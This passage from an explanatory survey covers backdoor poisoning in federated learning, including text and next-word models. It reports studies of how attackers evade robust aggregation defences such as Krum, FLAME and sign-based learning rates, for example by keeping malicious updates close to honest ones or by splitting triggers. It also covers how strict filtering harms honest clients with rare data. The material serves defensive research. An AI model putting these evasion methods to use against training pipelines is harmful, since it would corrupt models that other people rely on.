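The weaker attacker could change only its training data, so it mixed edge-case examples with ordinary ones and trained normally. On photographs, Krum and Multi-Krum mostly stopped this attack, because training on the unusual examples tended to move the model a long way from where it started. The geometric median did not stop it. Wang and colleagues suggest that the attacker could still plant the backdoor gradually over many rounds. On tweets, Krum stopped the weaker attacker but Multi-Krum did not, which suggests that the malicious updates were too unusual to be the single update Krum selects, but not unusual enough to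 be left out of the group Multi-Krum averages.

The stronger attacker could also change the training procedure, and it kept its model within a fixed distance of the current global model. With careful tuning, this attack passed every defence in the comparison, including Krum, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. Krum made the attack more effective, because whenever it selected the attacker's update, it ignored all the honest ones.

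The backdoor was weak when attackers trained on too few edge-case examples or on edge-case examples alone. Wang and colleagues also varied how often attackers took part, from every round to one round in a hundred, and, in separate tests, the share of malicious clients, from 0.5% to 5%. The backdoor took longer to appear when attackers were rare, but it still appeared if training continued for long enough.

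### An attack designed for Krum's selection

Subramanian, Khan and Islam (2026), in *Bypassing Krum*, went further and trained the malicious update to get a low Krum score. Their attacker knows that the server uses Krum or Multi-Krum but can't see the honest updates or the scores. It trains several clean models on parts of its own labelled data to estimate what honest updates look like. It then trains a backdoored model and adjusts it until it is close to the densest group of clean ones.

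In the main experiment, 100 clients with heterogeneous data trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 for 100 rounds. The server sampled ten clients per round, always including three attackers, the most that Krum can tolerate among ten. The table compares the new attack with two older ones: scaling up a backdoored update, and the 2018 method of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which also penalises updates that look abnormal. Each cell shows main-task accuracy followed by attack success rate, in per cent.

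| Rule | Scaled-up backdoor | 2018 method | Selection-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 92.2 / 98.5 | 92.7 / 100 | 94.4 / 95.6 |
| Krum | 84.0 / 7.9 | 71.3 / 76.0 | 91.8 / 100 |
| Multi-Krum | 94.4 / 5.4 | 93.0 / 99.5 | 93.1 / 99.7 |

Krum and Multi-Krum both stopped the scaled-up backdoor, which succeeded almost every time with averaging. Against Krum, the selection-aware attack worked much better than the 2018 method, which planted the backdoor less reliably and damaged the main task. Against Multi-Krum, the 2018 method already worked almost perfectly, which left little room for improvement.

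Krum selected a malicious update in 29 of the 100 rounds with the new attack, up from 9 in the comparison. The attackers sent three of the ten updates in every round, so random selection would have picked one of theirs in about 30 rounds. The attack only made malicious updates about as likely to be selected as honest ones, but this was enough because each selected update took effect undiluted. Under Multi-Krum, the server included 175 of the 300 malicious updates, up from 62 in the comparison.

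Subramanian and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. Averaged over all 100 rounds, the full attack had a success rate of 88.1% under Krum, with a main-task accuracy of 85.6%. Removing the term that imitates Krum's score lowered average success by only 2 points, but main-task accuracy then dropped below 75% in 17 rounds after the backdoor had taken hold, up from 3. Replacing the varied clean models with a single one lowered average success by 12 points, to 76.1%. Estimating the honest updates well therefore contributed more to the attack's success than imitating Krum's score, which mainly kept the model usable.

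With one attacker in each round instead of three, the attack still reached a 98.2% success rate under Krum, with a main-task accuracy of 91.8%. It also worked on two handwritten-character datasets and at several levels of heterogeneity. On the most heterogeneous version of CIFAR-10, its success rate was 98.2% and main-task accuracy was 87.8%.

The attack also worked against the trimmed mean, which it was not designed for, with 97.7% success and 95.0% main-task accuracy. The trimmed mean had blocked the backdoor in the two-parameter example, but only because all honest workers sent the same trigger value, which rarely happens in a real network. Subramanian and colleagues report no simpler attack on the trimmed mean for comparison, so the success there may not depend on the selection-aware design.

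These results come from one research group and a network with only about 270,000 parameters, a tenth the size of the image classifier that Bagdasaryan and colleagues attacked in 2018. The main figures describe the model after the final round, and under Krum the model changed considerably from round to round. Other groups would have to repeat the experiment, preferably with larger models, before anyone could treat 100% as a typical success rate. The more general finding, that attackers can pass Krum by keeping their updates close to honest ones, agrees with the earlier experiments.

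### Attacks split among several clients

When several attackers take part in the same round, they can split the enlarged update into shares that add up to one backdoored model, as Bagdasaryan and colleagues had them do in the 2018 experiments. If a single attacker needs to multiply its update by 100, four attackers need to multiply theirs by only 25 each, so each update looks less extreme.

Attackers can also divide the backdoor among themselves. Subramanian and colleagues cite DBA, a 2020 method, as an example of a distributed attack. If the trigger is a patch of pixels, each attacker can train on a different fragment of it. The model learns to respond to every fragment, and the attackers later use the complete patch to activate the backdoor.

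Splitting the trigger works well against averaging, which combines all the contributions, but it can be a disadvantage against Krum. In the example with seven workers, Krum accepted the attackers' vectors partly because they were identical. Suppose instead that the trigger has two parts with one weight each, and the attackers send (1.02, v, 0) and (1.02, 0, v). The squared distance between these vectors is 2v². Krum selects one of them only if v is below about 0.045, whereas the limit for identical vectors is about 0.117. Krum also adopts only one vector per round, so only one part of the trigger advances in each round.

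A split attack works better against Multi-Krum. With v = 0.05 and m = 5, the server includes both malicious vectors in its average, and each trigger weight moves by 0.01 per round, so both parts of the backdoor grow together.

Colluding attackers who face Krum do better by sending nearly the same update, which agrees with the BackFed result mentioned earlier.

### How long a planted backdoor lasts

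If a robust rule excludes an attacker from most rounds, the backdoor has to survive until the attacker's next accepted update. How long it survives depends heavily on when it is planted. Bagdasaryan and colleagues planted the "pasta from Astoria is delicious" backdoor at different points in a 10,000-round training run that used plain averaging. Backdoors from the earliest rounds soon disappeared, because the model was still learning common patterns and the honest updates were large and consistent. Later in training, honest updates mostly reflected peculiarities of individual users and cancelled out, so the backdoor lasted a long time.

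How long a backdoor lasted also depended on its wording. Backdoors triggered by a common phrase, such as "like driving", faded sooner, probably because honest users had typed the phrase too. An uncommon target word, such as "Jeep", had the same effect. Even this weak backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds after a single attack. In the word-prediction model, 94% of the parameters represent individual words, and a client updates only those for words in its own data. Honest clients therefore rarely update the parameters for an unusual phrase.

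The success rate of the image backdoors, by contrast, dropped after the attack and then rose again, although the attacker had left. Bagdasaryan and colleagues explain that the attacker had used small steps to find a backdoored model near the current one, and that most models around the backdoored one had no backdoor. Honest clients took larger steps, which at first moved the model to one without the backdoor. But the attack had already moved the model toward the backdoor, and further training was likely to bring it back to a model that had one.

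The sandal attack was less durable. Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that it has to be repeated in every round, because it enlarges the part of the update that encodes the wrong label, and the model quickly loses such abrupt changes. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* partly supports this. When the server sampled ten of 100 workers, the model did not give the wrong label after some of the rounds with only honest workers, though it did at the end of training.

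All these measurements of durability used averaging, but the experiment by Subramanian and colleagues offers some evidence for Krum. Krum selected an attacker's update in 29 of 100 rounds, yet the attack success rate was above 90% in 63 rounds, so the backdoor must have survived many rounds in which Krum selected an honest update. With the 2018 method, success exceeded 90% in only 24 rounds. However, the attackers kept submitting updates until training ended, so the experiment does not show how long the backdoor would have lasted if they had stopped.

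### When Krum blocks a backdoor

Several experiments found that Krum works well against backdoors. In one of the most recent, Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate how soon a jet engine will fail (*Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*). Four clients, representing airlines, each held simulated sensor records from 50 engines. One client planted a backdoor that made the model report an engine as healthy when its record ended with an unusually low reading from a temperature sensor. The attack success rate was the share of records from engines close to failure that the model labelled "not faulty" when this trigger was present.

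With averaging, the attack succeeded 94.9% of the time, and the model's accuracy on ordinary records did not change measurably. Krum reduced the success rate by about a factor of ten. Mitra and colleagues ran each experiment with five random seeds, which makes an accidental result unlikely. When they applied Krum only to the shared part of the network and let every client train its own final layers, the success rate fell to 2.8% and accuracy dropped slightly. Training their own final layers did not protect honest clients unless the server also used Krum.

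Four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee, which requires at least five when one is Byzantine. Krum's formula still gives a result, but each client's score is then just the distance to its nearest neighbour. The two clients closest to each other therefore tie for the lowest score, and the server picks one of them. In this experiment, two clients had data from engines with one type of fault, and the other two had data from engines with two types. Whichever client was the attacker, two honest clients with the same kind of data remained, and they may often have been the closest pair.

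Mitra and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and repeated the tests with six clients, where Krum's condition holds for one attacker. They report that their findings also held at this size and on a harder engine dataset, so the small number of clients is not enough reason to dismiss the result. However, the network was very small, with 30,018 parameters.

More importantly, the attacker did not adapt to Krum. The malicious client changed 30% of its training records and then trained as an honest client would, without trying to resemble the others. Mitra and colleagues expect that Krum would probably fail against a more careful attacker. They cite a 2026 result by Foroughi and colleagues, in which poisoning only a few important layers of a network gave success rates of up to 97% and bypassed several defences, including Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean.

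The other experiments show the same division. The table gives the outcomes under Krum, with attack success rates where the studies report them.

| Study and task | Attacker ignores the rule | Attacker stays close to honest updates |
|---|---|---|
| Baruch and colleagues, photographs | not tested | 95.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, photographs | mostly blocked | succeeded |
| Wang and colleagues, tweets | blocked | succeeded |
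| Subramanian and colleagues, photographs | 7.9% | 100% |
| Mitra and colleagues, jet engines | about a tenth of the rate with averaging | not tested |

BackFed found Krum reliable against attackers who took part in many rounds, which is further evidence in the rule's favour. In a larger comparison, *Towards Understanding Quality Challenges of the Federated Learning for Neural Networks*, Eslami Abyane, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tested averaging, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean against four attacks, including a pixel-pattern backdoor. They ran each of 496 configurations ten times. No rule resisted all four attacks, and the best choice depended on the attack and the data. They did not redesign the attacks for each rule, so even this result may overstate how well the rules defend.

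The theory of Byzantine robustness assumes that attackers know the aggregation rule, so an attack that ignores the rule does not test Krum under the conditions it was designed for. Adapting an attack to the rule is not especially difficult. The selection-aware attack took 1.29 times as long to run as the 2018 method, and it required data similar to the honest clients' data but no access to their updates. Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less reliable when the attacker estimates the honest updates poorly, or when those updates are so close together that even a small deviation stands out. Close agreement is not a complete defence, since Baruch and colleagues succeeded when all workers drew data from one distribution, but they had 12 colluding workers from which to estimate the honest spread.

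Some real attackers cannot adapt in this way. An attacker who can plant false examples in a client's data but cannot change the training software has little control over the resulting update. Such attackers are already much weaker under averaging. In the image experiments of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an attacker using false data needed 20% of the clients to match what it could achieve with 1% by sending updates it designed. Krum's success against crude backdoors is most relevant to attackers who can only plant false data. Multi-Krum, which practitioners prefer, protects less reliably, since it let the poisoned tweets through.

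## The cost of strict filtering to honest workers with unusual data

Krum blocked the poisoned tweets that Multi-Krum let through, so an operator worried about backdoors might filter more strictly by assuming a larger f or averaging fewer updates. But a stricter rule also rejects updates from honest clients with unusual data, and it may harm those clients more than it hinders a careful attacker.

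### Why rare data look like a backdoor

Suppose a model classifies pictures as airplanes or trucks, and only one client has pictures of a certain airline's planes. A simple classifier assigns a picture x the probability p of being an airplane. One training step on the correct label changes the weights in proportion to (1 − p) · x. If an attacker labels the same picture "truck" to plant a backdoor, the change is proportional to −p · x. When the model is undecided, with p = 0.5, the honest and backdoor updates have the same length and point in opposite directions. The server has no way to identify the honest update without information about what the picture shows.

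If p is already 0.9, the false label produces an update nine times as long as the correct one, so the two are easier to tell apart. An attacker can hide this difference by shortening its update.

In this example, ten clients train a model with one weight for ordinary data and one for a rare class. Nine clients have no examples of the rare class and send the updates (0.6, 0), (0.7, 0) and so on to (1.4, 0). The tenth has all the rare-class examples and sends (1.0, 2.0). An attacker in its place, with the same pictures but the wrong label, would send (1.0, −2.0). The table shows how much each rule changes the rare-class weight when the server assumes f = 1.

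| Rule | Honest tenth client | Attacker as tenth client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0 | 0 |
| Krum | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-Krum, m = 9 | 0 | 0 |

Averaging keeps a tenth of the client's update on the rare class, which is enough to learn the class eventually. If the weight starts 2.0 from its best value and the client always sends the remaining distance, a step size of 0.1 closes 1% of the gap per round and half of it in 69 rounds. With the other three rules, the weight never moves. The tenth client's Krum score is 28.28, while the other nine score between 0.44 and 1.40.

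The two columns mirror each other because reversing the sign of one coordinate in every vector changes neither the distances nor the order of the magnitudes. Krum, Multi-Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and both medians therefore keep the same share of the honest update as of the malicious update with that sign reversed.

In practice the attacker has an advantage because it can adapt its update to the filter. Multi-Krum would include the tenth client if its rare-class entry were below about 0.36. An honest client runs the standard training program, sends 2.0 and is excluded, while an attacker can send −0.3 and wait, as in the earlier experiments.

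When a server assumes a larger number of attackers, f, it can ignore larger minorities of honest workers with unusual data. Chen, Zhang and Huang's argument about overestimating f implies that if only three of ten hospitals treat a rare disease, a server that assumes three attackers could ignore all three.

Noise added for privacy can worsen this problem. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses "geometric indistinguishability" for cases where noise makes honest updates about rare classes overlap more with malicious ones. The paper offers this as a way of thinking about the failure rather than as a theorem.

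### Which clients Krum selected

Wang and colleagues tested this with their pictures of Southwest Airlines planes. They divided the pictures among the attacker and ten honest clients, who labelled them correctly, and counted how often the server accepted each client's update. Krum never selected an update from any of the eleven. If it had chosen at random among the 200 clients, it would have picked one of the ten honest ones in about 5% of rounds.

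Multi-Krum accepted clients with these pictures only when several honest ones took part in the same round, so that each had a neighbour with a similar update. If 10 of 200 clients had such pictures and each round sampled 10 clients at random, two or more of them would appear together in only about one round in twelve.

In a second test, 90 clients held similar shares of CIFAR-10 and all took part in every round. One honest client, Client 0, also had 588 correctly labelled pictures of WOW Airlines planes, about as many as its CIFAR-10 pictures. Wang and colleagues measured fairness as the model's lowest accuracy on any client's data divided by its highest, so a value of 1 means equal accuracy across clients. Krum blocked the backdoor, but it also rejected Client 0, and the model classified the WOW planes poorly, which lowered the ratio. Without a defence, the ratio was higher, but the model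 learned the backdoor. Client 0 is an extreme case, so the test shows that Krum can reject an honest client but not how often this happens.

A defence can reduce accuracy on rare data even if it rejects no worker's update. Wang and colleagues weakened the backdoor by adding random noise to the combined update, but accuracy on correctly labelled Southwest planes fell more than accuracy on ordinary airplanes or on the whole test set.

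*An Analysis of Byzantine-Tolerant Aggregation Mechanisms on Model Poisoning in Federated Learning* (Roszel, Norvill and State, 2022) tested Krum, Multi-Krum, the geometric median and a cap on update length against backdoor attackers who took part at fixed intervals. Only one of the four stopped the attacks in every scenario. The study also found a significant fairness problem.

### Accuracy lost when nobody attacks

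Robust rules can discard useful updates even when every client is honest. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word-prediction model with median aggregation and no attacker, it reached 16.2% accuracy, compared with 19.3% for averaging, a relative drop of about a sixth. They argue that federated learning depends on letting a client with different data move the model, which a median prevents.

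Karimireddy and colleagues found larger losses in accuracy on handwritten digits. They made each digit rarer than the one before and trained with 20 honest workers, whose data were either similar or very different. In a separate test with 25 workers and equally common digits, five attackers all copied one honest worker's update in every round. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | Similar data, no attack | Different data, no attack | Different data, copied updates |
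|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 64.3 |
| Geometric median | 98.6 | 82.6 | 78.9 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 |

According to Karimireddy and colleagues, an accuracy below 90% in the second column means the model has learned only the two or three most common digits. The accuracy still seems high because those digits make up most of the data.

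The last column shows how an attacker can exploit the same weakness by copying one honest worker's updates. The copies are identical to honest updates, so filtering cannot identify them as false. They make that worker's data look typical, and the rule then ignores workers whose data are different. When the workers' data were similar, every rule stayed above 90% accuracy under the same attack.

Centred clipping did well because it shortens distant updates instead of rejecting them. In the ten-client case, with a starting guess of (1.0, 0) and τ = 0.5, it would move the rare-class weight by 0.05 per round, a quarter as far as averaging would. The attacker's update would also move the weight by 0.05 per round, in the opposite direction.

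### Who bears the cost

Results on data from real hospitals are less uniform. Malkani (2026), in *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, trained simple models on three sets of medical records, each divided among the institutions that the records came from. The server was set to tolerate one attacker, but all the institutions were honest. Heart disease is scored by accuracy, breast-cancer survival by the share of patient pairs ranked in the right order, and skin lesions by accuracy averaged over classes, all in per cent.

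| Rule, all institutions weighted equally | Heart disease, 4 hospitals | Breast cancer, 6 regions | Skin lesions, 6 centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 70.9 | 82.0 | 49.6 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.8 | 79.2 | 44.3 |
| Geometric median | 70.1 | 79.7 | 44.2 |
| Multi-Krum | too few hospitals | 81.2 | 48.0 |
| Krum | too few hospitals | 69.0 | 23.2 |
| Centred clipping | 73.4 | 81.9 | 49.4 |

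Krum reduced accuracy by 13 points on one task and by more than half on another. But robust aggregation does not always reduce accuracy or fairness. The median improved the heart-disease model and raised accuracy at the worst-served hospital from 66.6% to 69.8%.

Institutions with the most distant updates lost influence, and these were not always the smallest. On heart disease, the median gave the Swiss hospital, with 30 training patients, about half the influence of an equal share. On skin lesions, it did the same to the largest centre, which held 53% of the images. This kind of filtering helped the smallest centre, whose accuracy rose from 76.6% to 91.3% with the geometric median.

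Multi-Krum always rejected one of the six skin-lesion centres. Without an attacker, it rejected an honest centre that held about a tenth of the images. The model was 2 points better when the largest centre was malicious than when that centre was absent, because Multi-Krum rejected the attacker and kept the honest centre it otherwise dropped.

Malkani also measured how much accuracy a hospital loses on its own patients by staying out of the collaboration. The largest drops were 34 points for heart disease and 42 for skin lesions. All the models were linear, so larger networks might behave differently.

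When unusual data come from a social minority, filtering them out harms that group. *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2024) cites work by Touat and colleagues in which robust methods filtered out honest clients with rare data, particularly from minority groups. In *Can Private Machine Learning Be Fair?*, Rance and Svoboda report that attack-resistant training on private data often produces unfair models even when developers add fairness methods. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that a client wrongly flagged as an attacker may also lose payments, reputation and future work.

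### Personalised models

One reply is to stop requiring a single model to serve everyone. Each client can keep a personal model v that minimises its own loss plus a penalty for distance from the shared model w,

(λ/2) · ‖v − w‖².

The server can then filter strictly, because a client whose update it rejects still learns from its own data. In the ten-client case, suppose the tenth client's own loss for the rare-class weight is (v − 2)²/2 and the shared weight stays at 0. With λ = 0.1, the client's personal weight settles at 2/1.1, or about 1.82, close to its best value of 2.

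This reply holds only if an honest minority mainly needs to change its own model, while an attacker needs to change other people's. That is not true of a new user who has the same unusual handwriting as a rejected client but no labelled examples to train a personal model on. Personalisation also does little to remove a backdoor that has entered the shared model. If a client has no data containing the trigger, its own loss does not depend on the trigger weight, so the penalty sets that weight equal to the shared one. This fits the jet-engine experiment of Mitra and colleagues, in which clients' own final layers gave no protection unless the server also used Krum.

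### Grouping similar clients

The server can instead group clients with similar updates and train a model for each group. A client with rare data is then no longer an outlier, if other clients resemble it. Multi-Krum accepted honest clients with pictures of Southwest planes when several appeared together, which supports this idea.

Grouping assumes that honest minorities form consistent groups and that attackers either stand apart from those groups or are outnumbered within them. Colluding attackers can also form a consistent group by sending similar updates, and it is harder to guarantee that attackers are outnumbered in smaller groups. If ten attackers among 100 clients imitate ten honest clients with rare data, they make up half of that group. In the ten-client case, the tenth client would be alone in its group and gain nothing from the collaboration.

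### Mixing before aggregation

Mixing keeps one shared model but makes the updates more alike before aggregation. *ByzFL* (2025), a software library for testing robust methods, includes mixing because robust rules can misclassify honest updates as outliers.

Mixing updates before aggregation does not preserve the contribution of a lone client with rare-class data. If the server averages the ten updates in random pairs, one pair has a rare-class value of 1.0 and the other four have 0, so the median is still 0. Nearest-neighbour mixing also fails, because the lone client's update is not among the nine nearest vectors of any other client.

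The result changes if three of the ten clients hold the rare class and each sends 2.0. The median of the ten values is 0, and the mean is 0.6. When clients are paired at random, the three land in different pairs two times out of three. The median of the five pair averages is then 1.0, and otherwise it is 0, so the expected output is 0.67, close to the true mean. But three attackers who each sent −2.0 would shift the expected output to −0.67, while the median without mixing would block them. Mixing therefore relies on attackers being fewer than the honest minorities it is meant to protect, and it does not distinguish honest clients from an equally large group of attackers.

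### Asking the server for more information

These replies rely on the updates alone. Clients could also report their loss, but *FedPCA* (2025) found that clients with rare data and clients with wrong labels both have a higher loss than the rest. Raising or lowering the weight of high-loss clients therefore helps or harms both groups together.

*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the server a small set of correctly labelled examples, 20 per class in its tests. The server computes the update each class would produce and checks whether a client's update is a weighted sum of these with no negative weights. In the ten-client case, an honest update for the rare class would pass, but the same update with its sign reversed would fail. Against the most harmful of seven attacks on overall accuracy, FUSE scored 3.9 to 30.1 points higher than the best competing method, depending on the data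 set. It rejected at most 9.7% of updates from honest clients with high losses.

These tests did not include backdoor attacks. The guarantee also assumes that honest clients differ only in how many examples of each class they hold, so airplanes must look much the same on every client. It therefore covers a client with an unusual mix of classes, but not one whose airplanes look unlike the server's examples, as the Southwest planes do.

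## Defences designed against backdoors

Even a server with trusted examples of every class, as in FUSE, may have no information about the inputs a backdoor attacker targets. The simplest defence against backdoors limits how far each client can move the model, without trying to identify the attacker.

### Clipping and noise

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?*, tested a server that shortens every update longer than a limit M before averaging. An update Δ becomes

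Δ / max(1, ‖Δ‖/M).

Rejecting long updates would have the same effect, because an attacker who knows M can keep its update just short enough.

If each update is clipped to a length of at most M, one of n clients in a round can move the average by at most M/n. In the main test, 30 clients per round trained a classifier of handwritten digits, and one of them was malicious in every round. Without a limit, the attacker could multiply its update by 30 and replace the whole model at once. With M = 3, it could move the model by at most 0.1 per round, and the attack failed. Accuracy on the main task hardly changed. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so this limit affected few of them. With M = 5, the attacker could move the model by up to 0.17 per round, and clipping alone did not stop the attack.

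Malicious clients can still move the model far in small steps. If they send a share ε of all updates, they can move it by up to εMT in T rounds. With ε = 1/30 and M = 3, that is 10 after 100 rounds, or five times the length of a fairly long honest update. Sampling more clients per round does not help if the malicious share stays the same. Honest training may undo some of the movement, as it did for the trigger weight when honest data contained the trigger. If it removes a tenth of the accumulated movement each round, the attackers can move the model no farther than 1, but there may be no limit if honest data never contain the trigger.

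This may explain why two groups reached different conclusions about clipping. Sun and colleagues' backdoor made the model read certain people's 7s as 1s, and honest clients could hold correctly labelled images of the same kind. In *Defending against Backdoors in Federated Learning with Robust Learning Rate*, Ozdayi, Kantarcioglu and Gel (2020) used a small plus sign that no honest client had in its data. They trained the same type of network on handwritten digits for 500 rounds, with a tenth of the clients malicious. Clipping to M = 0.5 and adding noise lowered the attack success rate only from 99.3% to 99.2%. The limit was strict, since honest updates had lengths of 1.5 to 2 without clipping, but it shortened those updates too and left the attackers with the same share of the influence.

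In the first of these studies, with M = 5, Sun and colleagues weakened the backdoor further by adding a small random number to every parameter, with little effect on the main task. The noise may help because it disturbs all the parameters at once, which can break a backdoor that depends on their exact values. It cannot have worked by cancelling the attackers' push, because random errors largely cancel over many rounds and a steady push does not. After 100 rounds, the push could reach 17, while the noise in any one direction would reach only 0.25 or 1.6, depending on whether 0.025 is its standard deviation or its variance (the paper calls it both).

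Clipping also limits only the total length of an update. In the example with seven workers and a trigger weight, a limit of 1.5 would leave every honest update unchanged. If the two attackers each sent (0, 1.5), they would move the average trigger value by 0.43, compared with 0.014 when they imitated the honest workers. To prevent this, the server has to check individual parameters.

### Comparing only the parameters that differ most

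Dim-Krum, which Zhang and colleagues designed for text classifiers, changes how Krum measures distance. Their analysis of detection errors showed that it is best to compare only the parameters that the backdoor shifts most. The server estimates which parameters these are by selecting those with the largest differences between client updates.

1. For each pair of clients, it finds the 0.1% of parameters in which their updates differ most and averages the absolute differences. This is the distance between the two.
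2. Each client's score is the sum of the distances to its nearest neighbours, plus 0.9 times its score from the previous round.
3. The server averages the lowest scorer with its neighbours and adds noise in proportion to the spread of the selected updates.

Suppose a model has a million parameters with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, and a backdoor shifts 100 of the parameters by 10σ. The Euclidean distance between the backdoored update and an honest one is only 0.25% larger than the distance between two honest updates. The average of the 1,000 largest parameter differences is about 11% larger, which is much easier to notice.

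Zhang and colleagues tested four kinds of text trigger on four datasets, with ten clients, one of them malicious. On average, the attack succeeded 94.4% of the time with plain averaging, 53.7% with Krum and 18.4% with Dim-Krum. Main-task accuracy was about 2 points lower with Dim-Krum than with averaging. Most of the 18.4% may be ordinary mistakes, since the model misclassified about 15% of clean inputs.

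The hardest trigger to defend against was a fixed, neutral sentence. Its backdoor succeeded 97.5% of the time under Krum and 22.2% under Dim-Krum. When Zhang and colleagues changed Dim-Krum to compute distances from all the parameters, the success rate rose to 99.9%. Separately removing the memory of earlier scores and the noise raised it to 52.9% and 64.2%, so the choice of parameters was necessary but not sufficient for the low rate.

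The defence relies on clients having similar data and on few of them being malicious. With moderately heterogeneous data, the backdoor's average success rate rose to 57.3%, and accuracy fell to 78.3%, compared with 85.4% accuracy for averaging. With four malicious clients out of ten, the backdoor's success rate was 53.7%. The memory also requires the same clients to return in every round.

Zhang and colleagues tried several attacks adapted to Dim-Krum, including one that kept each parameter's shift small relative to its estimated spread. None succeeded more than 17.8% of the time, but they were tested only with trigger words, which were easier to block than the trigger sentence. Dim-Krum also doesn't remove the advantage attackers get from sending identical updates. In the seven-worker example, if it compares only the largest difference, the attackers' two copies score 0.13, lower than the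 best honest vector's 0.20.

### Reversing parameters on which clients disagree

In the defence by Ozdayi and colleagues, the server adds up the signs of the clients' updates for each parameter, as in a sign-based majority vote. If the absolute value of the sum is at least a threshold θ, the server applies the average update as usual. Otherwise, it applies the average with its sign reversed. The server does not try to identify malicious clients.

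In the seven-worker example with θ = 3, all seven workers agree on the direction of the ordinary weight's change, so it updates normally. Only the two attackers vote on the trigger weight, and their votes sum to 2. This is below θ, so the server reverses their push from 0.014 to −0.014, moving the weight away from the backdoor.

The method worked well on pictures of clothing, where the attackers put a plus sign on sandals and labelled them as sneakers. The results, in per cent, were:

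| Method | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 1 | 93.5 |
| Average | 100 | 93.4 |
| Average with clipping and noise | 100 | 93.2 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 100 | 92.8 |
| Sign-based learning rate | 0 | 92.9 |

On CIFAR-10, the method lowered success from 88.6% to 9.0%, close to the 6.6% measured without an attack. Accuracy fell by about 2 points.

The threshold must exceed the number of malicious clients but be low enough for the honest ones to reach. This becomes difficult late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise. If 34 clients vote at random and θ = 7, the sum falls short about 77% of the time, and the server then moves the parameter in the direction that raises the loss. The convergence theorem assumes that the probability of this is below 25%. Ozdayi and colleagues observed slower convergence. They found that the server could train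 normally at first and switch the defence on near the end to remove a backdoor.

An attacker might try to exploit the reversal by sending the opposite of what it wants. This would work in the seven-worker example, because no honest worker votes on the trigger weight. In a real network, honest clients do vote, and attackers cannot easily predict which parameters the server will reverse. Attackers who tried this in experiments, by reversing their loss, failed.

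*On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023) describes a subtler attack, F3BA, that did defeat the defence. Malicious clients selected about 1% of the parameters in each layer, choosing those that mattered least to the main task. They flipped the signs of these weights so that the trigger produced a strong response, adjusted the trigger to fit, and then trained on clean and triggered images. The attack changed so few parameters that the server reversed about as many as it would have without the attack. It succeeded on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set with 200 classes on which two older attacks failed. Four of the 20 clients were malicious, a much larger share than an attacker could usually control in a service with millions of users.

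### Filtering, clipping and noise together

Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues (2021) expect some malicious updates to get past any filter, so *FLAME* adds two more steps after filtering.

1. The server measures the angle between every pair of updates and looks for a dense cluster that contains more than half of them. It rejects all the others.
2. It clips the accepted updates to the median length of all the updates it received.
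3. It averages them and adds noise in proportion to that median length.

Scaling an update up does not change its angle, so an attacker cannot get past the first step by making an update longer. In the second step, the median keeps the limit within the range of honest lengths as long as fewer than half the clients are malicious. Unlike a fixed M, this limit also falls as honest updates shrink during training.

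The first two steps let the server use much less noise. In a test on network traffic with 40 malicious clients out of 100, removing the backdoor completely with noise alone lowered accuracy to 54.2%. With all three steps, a tenth as much noise was enough, and accuracy was 100%.

The next table gives results, in per cent, against the 2018 attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues. The Reddit task is next-word prediction, where low accuracy is normal.

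| Rule | CIFAR-10, main-task accuracy | CIFAR-10, attack success | Reddit, main-task accuracy | Reddit, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, no attack | 92.2 | – | 22.7 | – |
| Average | 89.8 | 81.9 | 22.6 | 100 |
| Krum | 56.7 | 100 | 9.6 | 100 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 50.1 | 0 | 22.0 | 0 |
| FLAME | 91.9 | 0 | 22.3 | 0 |

Nguyen and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how the filter worked. Eighty of 200 clients each poisoned a different share of their data, between 5% and 20%, so that no clear gap separated them from honest clients. The filter missed nearly all of them. With filtering alone the backdoor succeeded every time, but adding clipping and noise stopped it in every case.

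They support the noise step with a theorem from differential privacy, a method for limiting how much any record can affect a result. The theorem adds noise with a standard deviation of λ times the clipping limit, where

λ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

The probability of any outcome with poisoned data is then at most e^ε times its probability with clean data, plus δ. The formal argument covers only linear models, and useful values of ε require far too much noise, so the case for FLAME depends on its experiments. For ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, λ must be 4.8. In the image classifier, which has 2.7 million parameters, the noise from one round would then be about 8,000 times as long as the median update. With λ = 0.001, the noise would be only 1.6 times as long, but ε would be about 4,800, which is too large for the bound to be useful.

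*Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Federated Learning through Frequency Domain* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a later attack that got past FLAME. Each malicious client trained a clean model and a backdoored one, reduced the influence of the neurons that responded mainly to the trigger, and pulled the backdoored model towards the clean one. Ten of the 1,000 clients were malicious, and the server sampled ten clients per round. On pictures of clothing, the attack succeeded 97.6% of the time under FLAME, with a main-task accuracy of 90.7%. FLAME accepted about 80% of the malicious updates and rejected about 40% of the honest ones. The attack failed completely when Qiao and colleagues removed the term that pulled the backdoored model towards the clean one.

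All clients in this test drew data from the same distribution, so a malicious client could estimate an honest update from its own data. The attack was much weaker when only one of the 1,000 clients was malicious.

Qiao and colleagues also report success against the sign-based method, but that result is hard to interpret. They set the threshold at 40, which ten votes can never reach, so the server would have reversed the update to every parameter in every round.

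### A small trusted dataset

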